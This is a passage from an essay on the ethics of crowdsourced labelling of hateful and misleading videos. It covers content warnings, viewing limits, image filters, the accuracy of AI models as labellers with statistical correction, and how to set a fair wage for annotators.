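Both of Qian's studies describe the tools that requesters had in 2025. When requesters set up a task, Prolific asks them whether it contains disturbing content or sensitive topics. They can add keywords and limit the task to workers who have agreed to see sensitive material. Prolific's guidelines also advise requesters to put a warning in the task description. Workers can report a task, and Prolific may then remove it.

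Requesters on Mechanical Turk can require an "adult content" qualification, which restricts a task to workers aged 18 and over. Workers cannot tell from this qualification whether to expect nudity or a beating, so they depend on whatever the requester puts in the description and keywords.

Even Prolific relies on requesters to recognise and declare sensitive content. When Qian and colleagues asked requesters what "sensitive" meant, one thought of workers' private information, another of topics that upset only people with a particular past, and a third of the notices before films on Netflix. One said he rarely read the platform's definition. A list of specific questions, such as "Does any video show a real injury?", would leave less room for such differences.

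Platforms also make it hard to learn when a warning has failed. One requester in the companion study found that only workers who finished the task saw the feedback form, so it missed those who had left in distress. Another adapted a survey tool to ask workers for feedback when they tried to leave early.

### Two warnings from video studies

The YouTube audit and Albadi and colleagues' study of Arabic videos show how much practice varies. The audit included a notice about possible misinformation in both the qualification test and the main task. This was a good choice because the test also contained videos and a worker might start the main task days later. But the notice did not cover the racist terms that some videos could contain.

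Albadi and colleagues used a one-line warning that videos might be hateful, violent or radical. Workers also need to know how violent the videos are and which groups they attack, which is harder to fit in one line. "Violent" could describe both a preacher shouting and an execution. The researchers partly made up for this by letting workers quit with pay if the warning had misled them.

### A sample warning

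A requester with a batch of hateful videos could post the following notice in the task listing, where workers can read it before they accept. The figures are invented placeholders.

> This task contains hateful videos. You will watch 10 videos, about 25 minutes in all, and label each one hateful, offensive or neither. Most batches include slurs against Black, Jewish or Muslim people, and about one in five shows a real person being beaten. We removed every video of a death or sexual violence that we found, but we have not watched them all. Some people feel angry, sad or anxious afterwards, and scenes may come back to them over the next few days. It can help to remember that you are examining this material and do not have to answer it. You can stop at any time by pressing "Submit finished videos", and we will pay you for each one you have labelled. We will not reject your work for stopping.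 If something upsets you, you can write to the researcher named below, who knows these videos and replies within a day.

The warning's opening sentence uses the word "hateful" because many workers will read no further, and that word gives them enough information to decline. The warning then gives the amount of video they would watch and the groups it attacks, because informed consent depends on both.

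A platform employee suggested telling workers their odds of seeing a type of content, for example 1 in 100. If those are the odds for each video and the videos are in random order, about 22% of workers who label 25 videos will see that content at least once. The notice therefore gives the odds for a whole batch. It gives them for beatings but not for the label "hateful", because workers who read that four in ten videos are hateful might adjust their answers to match.

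Someone has to watch a random sample to estimate these odds, and a small sample can mislead. A requester who watches 60 videos and finds no beatings can't rule out that 1 in 20 of the rest contains one, so the notice says that nobody has watched them all. If a promise that workers will see no deaths turned out to be false, it would be worse than no promise.

The sentence on reactions is modelled on the detailed warning in Willems's experiment. That warning described both the content and the reactions, so we can't tell from the experiment which part made the difference. Mentioning reactions could also worry people needlessly, so the notice says "some people" and mentions only mild effects. The advice that follows is a form of reappraisal. It adds one sentence and may do nothing, but according to the psychologists' association, Bridgland's team noted that warnings typically describe distressing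 reactions without explaining how to reduce them.

The button and the promise of partial pay, described in the discussion of consent, let annotators stop without losing all their pay. Several workers in Qian's co-design study asked for partial pay, and one requester said he would still want to use the data from people who left early.

The notice names a person because workers in the same study cared about who offered help. One said nobody would call an outside helpline, and that whoever sets the task should provide their own. Another said a reply from the requester made her feel "heard and sane". But a researcher cannot replace a counsellor, and should have the details of a local crisis service ready for anyone who needs more help.

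The notice takes about a minute to read. A requester should repeat it at the start of the task, and also before the qualification test if the test contains similar videos. If a later batch contains a new kind of content, such as footage of self-harm, workers need a new warning before they accept the batch.

### Warnings for readers

Papers about hate speech often begin by warning readers that the text contains offensive examples. This lets readers skip those passages, but it does not protect the annotators, who watched the videos before anyone wrote the paper. It also does not show what annotators knew when they accepted the task. Researchers could publish the exact warning annotators saw, where it appeared, and how many people declined or stopped after reading it. Other requesters could then reuse the wording, and reviewers could see whether "we warned annotators" meant a full description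 or two words in a list of keywords.

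## Can annotators watch less, or can AI models watch instead?

A warning mainly helps people who leave. For annotators who stay, requesters can limit the amount of harmful footage, make it less vivid, or have an AI model watch some of it instead.

### Limits on a day's viewing

Das and colleagues limited the students who labelled *HateMM* to 10 videos a day, released 30 a week, and advised a break of at least 10 minutes after each video. They also met the students regularly to check that the work was not harming their mental health.

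The videos averaged 2.4 minutes and took about twice that long to label, so 10 videos meant about 48 minutes of work a day. About four in ten videos were hateful, with 1.71 minutes of marked hate in each. A typical day's batch therefore contained just under 7 minutes of hateful footage, or about 14 if the students watched everything twice. The videos varied greatly in length, so a student who drew several long ones could spend far more than 48 minutes labelling. For this reason, a daily limit in minutes would be safer than one based on the number of videos.

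Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *ImpliHateVid*, followed a very similar procedure for 2,009 videos, half of them hateful. They advised breaks of 10 to 15 minutes and held check-in meetings, but they allowed 20 videos a day and released 50 a week. At the *HateMM* students' pace, 20 of their videos, which averaged 2.6 minutes, would take about an hour and three quarters, more than double the daily annotation time in *HateMM*.

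Neither team cites a test of its limits. Both cite the same 2006 study on negative psychological effects, which gives no reason to choose 10 videos over 20. Researchers could easily test the limits by assigning annotators at random to one or the other, then asking about distress each evening and again a week later. They should also vary the number of days. Spence and DeMarco linked distress to daily viewing, so watching 30 videos over three days might be less distressing than watching them over seven.

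The evidence on breaks is thin too. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of ways to alter hateful text for moderators, describes an experiment in which people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text were shown cute and relaxing images during breaks. The images had no positive effect, but rest itself might still help.

Wang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *HateClipSeg*, encouraged their ten student annotators to take breaks and let them skip any video without penalty, but set no limit on how much they watched. This allows for differences between people, though a student eager to finish may never take a break.

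Such limits are hard to impose on crowdworkers. A requester can cap how much each worker does on her own task. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, for example, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) used a tool that limited each Mechanical Turk worker to one batch of nine images. But a worker who reaches the cap can go straight to another requester's task.

Breaks are harder still, because pay per task rewards speed. A worker who spends 4.8 minutes on a video and then rests for 10 works only about a third of each hour, so her hourly earnings fall by about two thirds unless the requester pays for the breaks. She may well fill them with other tasks, which could be just as unpleasant. Regular meetings are practical with four students but not with the 544 crowdworkers who labelled *MetaHarm*. A requester can release a few videos a day and block each worker until the next day, but the labels will take longer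 to collect.

### Blurring, greyscale and cartoon filters

Das, Dang and Lease tested whether people could sort images into sexual, graphic and safe while seeing less of them. Some workers saw the original images, and others saw a medium or strong blur that they could not remove. Three more groups started with a strong blur. One could reduce it with a slider, another could clear small areas permanently by clicking, and the third could clear them briefly by hovering the mouse over them.

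The fixed blur lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points at medium strength and 27 at full strength, while hovering did not lower it. Hovering also seemed to make the work less tiring. In the hover group, 18% agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by such a job, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals. Clicking had no such benefit, and 51% of that group expected to feel drained, perhaps because revealing an image took so many clicks.

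These results are encouraging, but workers looked at nine images and then imagined a job, and each group had only a few dozen people. None of the three adjustable designs reduced negative feelings at the time.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) studied real moderators at Google. The moderators reviewed ordinary images for two weeks, then greyscale or blurred ones for two more. Greyscale improved their positive feelings without making their reviews noticeably worse, while blurring irritated them and lowered their positive feelings. Neither changed their negative feelings. Everyone saw the ordinary images first, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting the change to help.

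A larger experiment, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Takarangi and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from either filter. It randomly assigned 309 Mechanical Turk workers to see 32 mostly disturbing images in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. The three groups did not differ in mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories during a five-minute reading task afterwards. People in the blur group reported trying hard to imagine the hidden details, which may be why the blur did not help.

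In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% chose the originals, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose a filter tended to believe it had softened the images, but their mood and anxiety changed about as much as everyone else's. Requesters therefore shouldn't rely on asking annotators whether a filter helped.

Accuracy was almost identical in all the groups, at about 13.5 correct answers on 14 clear violations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lewitzka and colleagues had picked images that people could recognise through the blur and excluded participants who got more than three of the 14 wrong.

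All three studies used still images, but Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) used video in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*. They showed 280 Mechanical Turk workers, in groups of 40, ten clips of car crashes without injured people and asked about the weather, the location and the number of cars. The workers rated ten negative emotions before and after the task.

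| Version | Negative emotions that rose significantly | Correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blur | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyscale | 6 | 21.1 |
| Cartoon filter | 0 | 13.2 |
| Pleasant videos between the clips | 1 | 21.1 |

The cartoon filter, which redraws each frame in flat colours, did best on mood but by far the worst on accuracy. A filter that makes it hard to count cars would surely make it hard to read a slogan on a banner. Pleasant videos, such as baby animals or landscapes, seem a better option because they left the clips untouched and accuracy fell only slightly. However, Lee and colleagues counted the significant changes within each group and did not test whether the groups differed. It is also unclear whether pleasant videos would offset the effect of watching a call to violence against one's own community.

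The experiments give little reason to expect a fixed blur or greyscale to protect annotators. A blur that annotators can lift themselves is more promising, but it might backfire on video, since a person who sees only a small moving window may have to replay the worst moments to understand them.

### What an altered video hides

Requesters can also mute the sound, show still frames, offer the transcript first or cut the video into short segments. None of the four experiments compared videos changed in these ways with the full video, so the effect on annotators' mood is uncertain.

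| Change | What it can hide | How a label could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Faces, gestures, text on screen | Abusive text over a picture of a rabbi becomes an ordinary portrait |
| Greyscale | Colour | An annotator misses the colours of an extremist flag |
| Muted sound | Tone, shouting, music | A sarcastic reading of a slogan seems sincere |
| Still frames | Movement, speech, order of events | A wave looks like a Nazi salute |
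| Transcript first | Images, tone, who is speaking | Polite talk over racist pictures seems harmless |
| Short segments | What came before and after | A speaker quotes a slur, and her criticism of it falls in the next segment |

Some companies already use these methods. In 2019 Facebook let its moderators mute and blur videos, and they could sometimes decide from the text alone, according to a press report that Das, Dang and Lease cite.

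Sound and images both help identify hateful videos. Das and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the text, sound and images of *HateMM*. The sound classifier worked best on videos with shouting and aggression, and the image classifier on videos that showed hateful acts and a victim. A classifier that combined all three did better than any one alone. An annotator who mutes a video, even with captions on, therefore loses evidence that the label may depend on.

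Transcripts can also be shortest where annotators most need them. In *ImpliHateVid*, hateful videos contained 80 to 85 words on average, against 175 in the others. Reading the transcript first still suits misleading medical videos. It can also help with hateful ones if annotators may stop reading as soon as the label is clear, and play the video only when the transcript isn't enough to decide.

Showing annotators only short segments could in principle spare them a good deal of hate, since one clear passage may be enough to label a whole video. *Revealing Temporal Label Noise in Multimodal Hateful Video Classification* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cut the *HateMM* videos at the points the students had marked. The hateful passages averaged 57 seconds, and their meaning often depended on the surrounding footage. The segments in *HateClipSeg* are shorter, averaging 9 seconds. Wang, Wang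 and Lee had annotators judge the whole video as well, which gave them the missing context but did not reduce how much they watched.

Before altering a whole dataset, a requester should have one group of annotators label a small sample of the original videos and another group label the altered versions. If the labels differ much, there is no point in having annotators watch the altered videos, because someone will have to watch the originals later.

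### How well do models label harmful videos?

Multimodal models can process images and text, and some can also process sound. Saffari and Pierri compared four of these models with native speakers on the 300 TikTok videos that their colleagues had labelled. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best, scoring 0.42 on whether a video was harmful when it received eight frames, the caption and a transcript. It scored 0.38 with the whole video and 0.17 with the text alone. The other three models stayed below 0.30. The students who labelled *HateMM* agreed with one another at 0.625, but they judged different videos and used a different definition of harm.

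Gemini was worse at identifying the kind of harm. Its main category matched the annotators' in only 29% of cases, or 54% when matches with a second category also counted. Google's safety filter also blocked about 1% of the videos in the main audit. This made the model miss more of the most explicit material. Among videos found by searching for a type of harm, the filter blocked 4.8% of those about nudity, 2.6% of sexually suggestive ones and 0.7% of shocking or graphic ones, but almost none about gambling or drugs.

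Rehman and colleagues tested older OpenAI models on hateful videos. The error rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Model and input | Dataset | Hateful videos missed | Other videos wrongly called hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transcript | *ImpliHateVid* | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, transcript | *HateMM* | 87% | 15% |
| GPT-4, video | *ImpliHateVid* | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4, video | *HateMM* | 0% | 100% |

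GPT-4 labelled every video hateful, so its labels can't be used to tell hateful videos from others. GPT-4o missed nearly all the hate when it was given only the transcript. Rehman and colleagues trained their own system on 1,283 labelled videos from their dataset, and it reached 88% accuracy on that dataset, but students had to watch the videos to label them.

Stronger models than any of these existed by late 2026, so the figures probably understate what a model can now do. They still show that performance depends heavily on the model and the input it receives, so a requester has to test the combination she plans to use on her own kind of video and compare its labels with human labels.

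A high score in that check does not guarantee a correct conclusion. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, Zhu and Gligorić (2026) had models label emotions in clips from the TV series *Friends*. According to the human labels, main characters were more likely than supporting ones to express negative feelings. The most accurate set-up, which used only the dialogue, led to the opposite conclusion because its errors were spread unevenly between the two groups. The same could happen in an audit of hate if a model missed more of it in one country than in another.

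Zhu and Gligorić recommend a correction called prediction-powered inference. The model labels every video, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample gives an estimate of the model's bias. For a simple percentage:

corrected rate = model's rate on all videos + (people's rate − model's rate, both on the sample)

Suppose a model labels 30% of 5,000 videos as hateful. On a random sample of 300 of them, the model labels 32% as hateful and people label 24%. The model's rate is 8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for all the videos is 22%. The final margin of error has to include the uncertainty from the sample.

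Correcting for a model's errors can change an estimate substantially. For the accounts in France that posed as 40-year-olds, Saffari and Pierri's uncorrected estimate of the share of harmful videos was at most 32%. The corrected estimate was about 49%, which moved it above the Italian figure.

### Does anyone still need to watch?

The case for using models depends on how much human viewing they can replace. Saffari and Pierri's six annotators each labelled 100 videos in about five days, for a total of 30 days of work. Gemini then labelled 5,227 videos, and the whole audit cost about $50 in fees. Having two people label each of those videos at the annotators' pace would have taken more than 500 days of work.

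The Belmont question of whether a study needs human subjects at all applies equally to annotators. When watching hateful videos may distress people and a model can do most of the viewing, a researcher who wants crowdworkers to watch 5,000 of them should give the workers a reason other than past practice.

Sometimes there is a good reason for people to watch, because they still have to make the labels that train a model or reveal its errors, as Das, Dang and Lease pointed out in 2020. But this justifies hundreds of viewings rather than thousands. Zhu and Gligorić cite research on images in which a few hundred human labels were enough to correct the results. Rare kinds of harm will require more, because a random sample of 300 videos may contain only two or three examples.

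The correction also works only for totals, so it doesn't help an uploader whose video the model has wrongly labelled. Researchers could release only the totals, or have a person check every video they intend to name as hateful. A model might speed up these checks, since *HateBuffer* reports that moderators can work faster when they are told why something breaks the rules. But an annotator who sees the model's label first may accept it, and then her own label is no longer an independent check.

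A more serious worry is that people will be left with the worst videos, as happened with *HateClipSeg*. Wang, Wang and Lee found 4,745 videos by searching for slurs, then used a model to keep only the 435 it predicted were hateful. This spared the students more than 4,000 videos, but 87% of those they did watch were offensive. The filter was also crude, as the students found hate in only 194 of the 435. The dataset does not show how much hate was among the videos the model rejected.

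Researchers can avoid much of this concentration. A random sample, which they need for the correction anyway, contains the ordinary mix of videos. If they need more hateful examples for training, they can mix harmless ones back in, although this takes annotators more time. They also don't have to make people watch the videos that a model refuses. Saffari and Pierri instead counted all their refused and failed videos as harmful, then as harmless, and their main results moved by no more than three points.

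Using models also takes away paid work. In the YouTube audit, crowdworkers gave 5,964 labels at 24 cents each, so replacing them with a model would have cost them about $1,400 in total. That is a small part of a research budget, but it matters to people with few other sources of income. The charge of paternalism doesn't apply here, because a researcher who no longer needs the work isn't singling anyone out. She has no duty to create harmful tasks so that people can earn money. A good use of the savings would be to pay the remaining annotators for breaks and unfinished batches.

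Sending a video to a commercial model also reduces the privacy of uploaders and bystanders. It gives another company a copy of every face in the video, and the people filmed have no say in that. Researchers can limit this loss of privacy by running a model on their own machines. Wang, Wang and Lee's filter was a version of Llama, whose weights anyone can download, so this is practical for at least some tasks.

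The hardest objection to answer is about who decides what is offensive. It matters little for misleading videos, because the claim that garlic cures COVID-19 is false whoever labels it. But when a model labels hateful videos, it replaces a judgement that the people under attack may want to make themselves. Saffari and Pierri gave their models a list of harms based on TikTok's own rules, so the models applied the company's idea of harm. If a model labels the interview about which doll is "going to rob you", people whom shop staff have followed on suspicion of stealing have no say in whether it is offensive.

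Ordinary crowdsourcing also often leaves out members of the group under attack, because three workers chosen at random may include none of them. A model makes the omission systematic, since it will judge every similar video in much the same way. Researchers could use the model to label the clear cases and pay members of the targeted group to judge some of the doubtful ones, with the right to refuse. Doubtful cases are often coded remarks and jokes rather than beatings, so these annotators could judge the videos where their views matter most without having to watch the most violent footage.

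## What is a fair wage for labelling a video?

Even when a model labels most of the videos, requesters have to pay the people who label the rest. They usually pay per video, whereas minimum wage laws and most people's sense of fair pay work by the hour. To compare the two, a requester needs to know how long each video takes:

hourly wage = price per video × 60 ÷ minutes per video

### How 24 cents becomes an hourly wage

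Jung and colleagues based their pay on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. They assumed that each video would take two minutes, which gives 24.2 cents per video, and paid 24 cents. A worker who took two minutes per video would therefore earn $7.20 an hour, five cents below the minimum. At the average time they measured, 1.5 minutes, the wage would be $9.60 an hour.

They measured this average when outside researchers tried out the labels on 13 videos, which lasted between 26 seconds and 42 minutes. At 1.5 minutes each, 13 videos take 19.5 minutes, but the longest video alone would take 21 minutes at double speed, so the researchers can't all have watched it through. The price is therefore based on people skimming long videos. A worker who watched the 42-minute video in full would earn about 34 cents an hour, and paying her the federal minimum wage would have cost $5.08 for that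 video.

Crowdworkers may also be slower than researchers who have studied misinformation for years. The workers had to apply an unfamiliar seven-label scale and type a reason of at least ten characters, and it is unclear whether the researchers' times included writing one. The extra half minute that Jung and colleagues allowed may cover the difference. In the study of Arabic videos by Albadi and colleagues, two of the researchers took 1.2 minutes per video and the crowdworkers took 1.3, but the researchers timed themselves on clear-cut examples. Jung and colleagues could have checked their estimate against their pilot on Mechanical Turk, which records how long each worker takes.

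Workers in the audit had to read detailed instructions and label four test videos before starting paid work. The paper mentions no pay for this. If the test took eight minutes, a worker who then labelled 15 videos at two minutes each earned $3.60 for 38 minutes, or $5.68 an hour. A worker who labelled 150 videos at the same pace earned $7.01 an hour, because the test took up a smaller share of their time. Anyone who failed the test would have earned nothing.

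### What other studies paid

Jo and Wojcieszak paid workers $2 to label 25 videos. The median worker finished in 18.37 minutes, which comes to $6.53 an hour. A worker had to finish within about 16.5 minutes to earn the federal minimum wage, so at least half earned less than that.

Albadi and colleagues paid 35 cents for a page of five videos. At 1.3 minutes per video, this was $3.23 an hour. They estimated $3.50 to $4.20 an hour, because they assumed a page took five to six minutes. They disqualified anyone who finished a page in less than five minutes, so no worker could earn more than $4.20 an hour.

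Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *It is just a flu*, paid 3 cents for each label on videos about COVID-19, vaccines, masks and the flat Earth. They give no labelling time with this price, so readers can't calculate the hourly wage. It would be $1.38 if each label took 1.3 minutes, as it did for Albadi's annotators, and only about $2.45 even at the median *MetaHarm* worker's 44 seconds per video.

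| Study | Price per video | Minutes per video | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | $0.24 | 1.5 (researchers) | $9.60 |
| Jo and Wojcieszak | $0.08 | 0.73 (median worker) | $6.53 |
| Albadi and colleagues | $0.07 | 1.3 (average without the fastest and slowest quarters) | $3.23 |
| Papadamou and colleagues | $0.03 | Not given | Unknown |

Papadamou and colleagues admit that their price was low and explain that they had many videos to label on a fixed budget. Three labels for each of about 6,650 videos cost them roughly $600, or an average of 60 cents for each of the 992 annotators. At 24 cents a label, the same money would have paid for about 830 videos, which might have been too few to train a good classifier. But an hour of an annotator's time is worth the same however small the budget, so a tight budget is a reason to label fewer videos or raise more money. A national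 ethics committee had approved the labelling, so a requester can't assume that approval means the pay is fair.

Jung and colleagues correctly note that they paid much more per label than earlier studies, including those by Albadi's and Papadamou's teams, but price per label is a poor way to compare studies. Albadi and colleagues say they paid four times the minimum wage in Egypt and Algeria. Even at $3.23 an hour, the pay would have been more than three times that minimum. The audit's workers earned roughly the American minimum wage.

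### How low prices reward skimming

Workers paid a fixed price per video earn more per hour if they watch less of each one. Someone who watches a ten-minute video in full for 24 cents earns $1.44 an hour, while someone who picks a label after one minute earns $14.40.

Low pay per video also leaves workers too little time to label carefully. To earn $7.25 an hour, a worker has to label a video every two minutes at 24 cents, every 40 seconds at 8 cents and every 15 seconds at 3 cents. In 15 seconds she can read the title and look at the opening shot, but she can't find out whether a man in a white coat is promoting a false cure or about to debunk it.

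Raising the price does not remove the incentive to skim. At 50 cents, a worker who skims the ten-minute video still earns ten times as much per hour as one who watches it all. But a higher price lets a careful worker earn a reasonable wage and gives her more to lose if the requester stops sending her work.

A better remedy is to pay according to length. A requester could sort the videos into groups by length and pay for the viewing time plus a minute for choosing the label and writing a reason. At $7.25 an hour, a two-minute video would pay 36 cents and a ten-minute one $1.33. If that makes long videos too expensive, the requester can tell workers how much of each to watch and pay for that much. Jo and Wojcieszak partly did this by telling workers to skim any video longer than five minutes. Their price of 8 cents was low even for skimming, but workers at least knew they weren't expected to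 watch an hour-long video in full.

Albadi and colleagues set a five-minute minimum per page to prevent skimming, but this can also penalise honest workers. They asked annotators to watch each video only until they could judge it, and to label it "unrelated" if it was deleted, off-topic or in another language without Arabic subtitles. Labelling an unrelated video takes seconds, and 17.5% of the videos were unrelated. A worker whose page contained several of them would have had to wait to avoid disqualification.

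### Unpaid time and rejected work

Crowdworkers earn less per hour than the price of their tasks suggests, because they also spend unpaid time searching for tasks, reading instructions and taking tests. Díaz and colleagues cite two estimates of this unpaid time. In one survey, workers spent 18 minutes on unpaid work for every hour of paid work. In another study, the median wage on Mechanical Turk fell from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour once researchers counted the unpaid time, which implies about 20 unpaid minutes per paid hour, close to the survey's figure.

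These figures predate 2022 and are out of date, as are the older surveys that found a median wage of about $2 an hour, with only 4% of workers earning more than $7.25. The platforms, tasks and workers have all changed since. The share of time that goes unpaid may have changed less than wages have, but requesters shouldn't rely on that either.

Old averages are an especially bad guide to what a requester should pay. Albadi and colleagues defend their rate partly by noting that it was slightly above the reported average on Mechanical Turk. If all requesters reason like this, they will use low wages in one study to justify low wages in the next.

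As a rough illustration, 18 unpaid minutes per paid hour would reduce the audit's $7.20 an hour to $5.54, and the more favourable $9.60 to $7.38. To make up for the unpaid time, a requester would have to raise the price by 30%, from 24 cents to 31.

It is debatable whether a requester owes workers anything for the time they spend looking for other people's tasks. But shop assistants are paid even when the shop is empty, and the requester benefits from having workers available at any hour. She also controls some of the time they spend searching. Jung and colleagues released their 1,988 videos 15 at a time, which let them check the work as it came in, but workers who wanted to continue had to watch for each new batch. A requester who wants small batches could message qualified workers when the next one is ready. Paying for the test and for time spent reading the instructions is easier to justify,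 since the requester alone decides how long they take.

Rejection reduces earnings further, and when the requester pays by the batch, a single rejection can leave a lot of work unpaid. A worker who completed three *MetaHarm* batches at the median pace and had one rejected would have earned $4 for 55 minutes, or about $4.35 an hour. The 94% of surveyed crowdworkers who had had work rejected or gone unpaid include people to whom this had happened only once, so the figure shows that the experience is nearly universal, but not how much income workers lose to it.

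According to Díaz and colleagues, unclear instructions often cause rejections, and workers have few ways to respond. A requester can block a worker who complains. Workers have built some defences, such as Turkopticon, a browser add-on where they review requesters and warn one another about bad ones. Requesters can also read these reviews, and may learn that a task takes twice as long as they thought.

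A requester should refuse payment only when there is good evidence of dishonesty, such as the identical answers and reasons that two workers submitted in the audit. Disagreeing with the other annotators is not enough, since the worker they outvoted may be right. The requester can leave doubtful labels out of the dataset and still pay for them. If she finds that she rejected honest work, she should reverse the rejection rather than just send the money, because the rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate.

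### Whose minimum wage?

Machine learning conferences disagree about which country's standard applies. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models understand aggressive videos, reprints the NeurIPS checklist, under which people who do data work should earn at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". The ACL's checklist instead includes a question about whether the pay is adequate given where the participants live.

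Neither checklist ensures that readers can work out the wage. Baker and colleagues answer "yes" to a question about instructions and compensation, but their explanation describes only the instructions and procedures. The question covers compensation "if any", so their annotators may have been unpaid. The checklist in the YouTube audit has an item for the hourly wage and the total spent on workers. Jung and colleagues gave the hourly wage and the price per label, from which readers can work out the total. Conferences could instead ask for the price, the median time that workers took, and the resulting hourly wage.

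#### The requester's minimum wage

The main reason to use the minimum wage where the requester is based is that a researcher would have to pay a local assistant at least that much, and hiring the same help through a website shouldn't be a way around the law.

However, a country can have more than one minimum wage. The US federal minimum has not risen since 2009, and many states require far more. In Washington State, where the audit's three researchers worked, the minimum was $15.74 in 2023. At two minutes per video, paying that rate would have meant 52 cents per video instead of 24, and about $1,700 more for the whole project. Jo and Wojcieszak worked in California, where the minimum was $16 in 2024. Paying the median worker that rate would have required $4.90 per batch instead of $2.

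Other countries have no general minimum wage. Cyprus, where Papadamou was based, introduced one only in 2023. The rule also fails to protect workers when the requester is in a poorer country than they are. A laboratory in India could follow it and pay American workers less than a dollar an hour.

#### The worker's minimum wage

A local standard takes account of what money buys where the worker lives. Albadi and colleagues could argue that their annotators were well paid for Egypt and Algeria. The annotators who answered a satisfaction survey seemed to agree, rating the pay 4.1 out of 5. But only 21 of the 151 took part, and they probably didn't include people who had failed the test or lost their place.

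If annotators are paid their own country's minimum wage, they earn very different amounts for the same work. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) hired 445 annotators through Prolific from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China to label versions of the same 300 memes. They report paying a fair wage. If they had paid each country's legal minimum, a German would have earned about seven times as much as a Mexican for labelling the same meme. This could also have distorted their comparison of cultures, because better-paid annotators might take more care. Paying everyone the same number of dollars wouldn't entirely solve the problem, as a dollar is a stronger incentive in Mexico than in Germany.

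#### A platform minimum or a living wage

In 2025 Prolific required researchers to pay at least $8 (£6) an hour and recommended $12 (£9). Mechanical Turk sets no hourly minimum. An advantage of a platform's rule is that the platform can enforce it by comparing the payment with the time participants actually take. But a platform also has to attract the researchers who pay to use it, and this may keep its minimum low. Prolific is a British company, yet even its recommended rate was well below the £12.21 an hour that British law guaranteed adult employees that year.

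A living wage is an estimate of what people need to earn to cover basic living costs. In Britain, the best-known voluntary rate for 2024–25 was £12.60 an hour, or £13.85 in London, which was not much higher than the legal minimum. The gap is much larger in parts of the US where the federal minimum applies. A living wage is the best of these standards in principle, but it depends on household size and local rents, which a requester doesn't know and shouldn't ask about.

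#### A workable rule

The most defensible wage floor is the minimum wage where the requester is based or where the worker lives, whichever is higher, including any state or city rate. This keeps a rich university from saving money by hiring abroad and a poor one from underpaying people who live somewhere expensive. If neither place has a minimum wage, the requester can use a living-wage estimate instead. The requester should apply the floor to the time crowdworkers need in a pilot, including the instructions and test.

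The requester should also decide how slowly someone can work and still earn the floor. If she bases the price on the median time, the slower half of workers will earn less than that. She could instead use the time in which nine out of ten workers finish, or pay a bonus to those who took longer for good reason. In the United States, she should also add a little for tax, because crowdworkers there are contractors and owe the whole of a payroll tax that employees split with their employer. Before income tax, a contractor needs about $7.80 an hour to keep what an employee keeps from $7.25.

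Albadi's study is the hardest case for this rule because its annotators already earned several times their local minimum wage, so it is not obvious that the researchers exploited them. Still, paying the US federal minimum would have raised the pay per page from 35 cents to 79 and the total cost by less than $1,000 before fees. An American university can usually afford that, and the money would have mattered more to the annotators than to the university.

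For larger datasets, cost is a serious objection to paying the minimum wage. Three crowdworker labels for each of the 19,422 videos in *MetaHarm* cost about $4,700 at 8 cents each. At California's minimum wage, the labels would have cost about $11,400, and the original budget would have covered only about 7,900 videos. A smaller dataset is a loss to science, but it also means fewer people watching harmful videos. If a project is worth doing only when its annotators earn less than the minimum wage, the researchers are asking them to subsidise it.

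### Should distressing videos pay more?

Many people think unpleasant or risky work deserves extra pay, and some companies have accepted this for content moderators. In 2019 Facebook announced a minimum of $22 an hour for contract moderators in the most expensive US cities, $2 more than for other contractors there. An hourly premium of $2 would add about 7 cents to the pay for labelling a two-minute video.

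Paying more for disturbing videos risks undue inducement, the danger of excessive pay that the Belmont commission warned about. Someone who knows that videos of beatings give her nightmares might take the task anyway because it pays more than the others. Those who need the money most are the most likely to do this, so a premium could direct the worst videos to the poorest annotators.

This is a weak argument for ordinary pay with no premium. Poor annotators who have nothing better will also take the task at $7.25 an hour, and will watch the same videos for less money. Raising the pay to $10 does not make the task more dangerous, and if it is too dangerous to offer at the minimum wage, no premium makes it acceptable. The requester has to reduce the risk, by removing the worst videos and limiting how many each person sees, before deciding what to pay.

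The worry is stronger when the premium depends on continuing. An annotator who gets an extra 7 cents per video earns more by watching a fortieth video of a beating, so she may keep going after she has begun to feel ill. A limit on the number of videos per annotator would help. Paying the premium as a fixed sum for starting the task would also help, although some people would then take the money and leave.

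A premium also conflicts with letting annotators choose a milder batch for the same pay. If the hateful batch pays more, a Muslim annotator who would rather not watch attacks on Muslims earns less for avoiding them. The requester could send the premium afterwards as an unannounced bonus, when it can no longer influence anyone's decision. But this works only once, since workers tell one another about bonuses. It also conceals part of the terms from people who are supposed to give informed consent.

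Paying for recovery time is a better way to compensate annotators. A requester could offer the same hourly rate for both batches and count breaks as working time in the distressing one. If each hour of viewing comes with 20 minutes of paid rest, a rate of $15.74 gives the annotator $20.99 for the session. She earns no more per hour than someone labelling videos about garlic cures, so she has little financial reason to choose the worse videos. She can also rest without losing income, though some annotators would still fill the breaks with other tasks.

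When a requester has only distressing videos to offer, a premium cannot draw workers away from a milder batch. A modest premium on top of a fair wage is then reasonable, provided that the warning is specific and workers can stop and still be paid for the work they have done. The usual mistake in this field is to pay too little, and 3 or 8 cents a video is very unlikely to cloud anyone's judgement.

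### What the law requires

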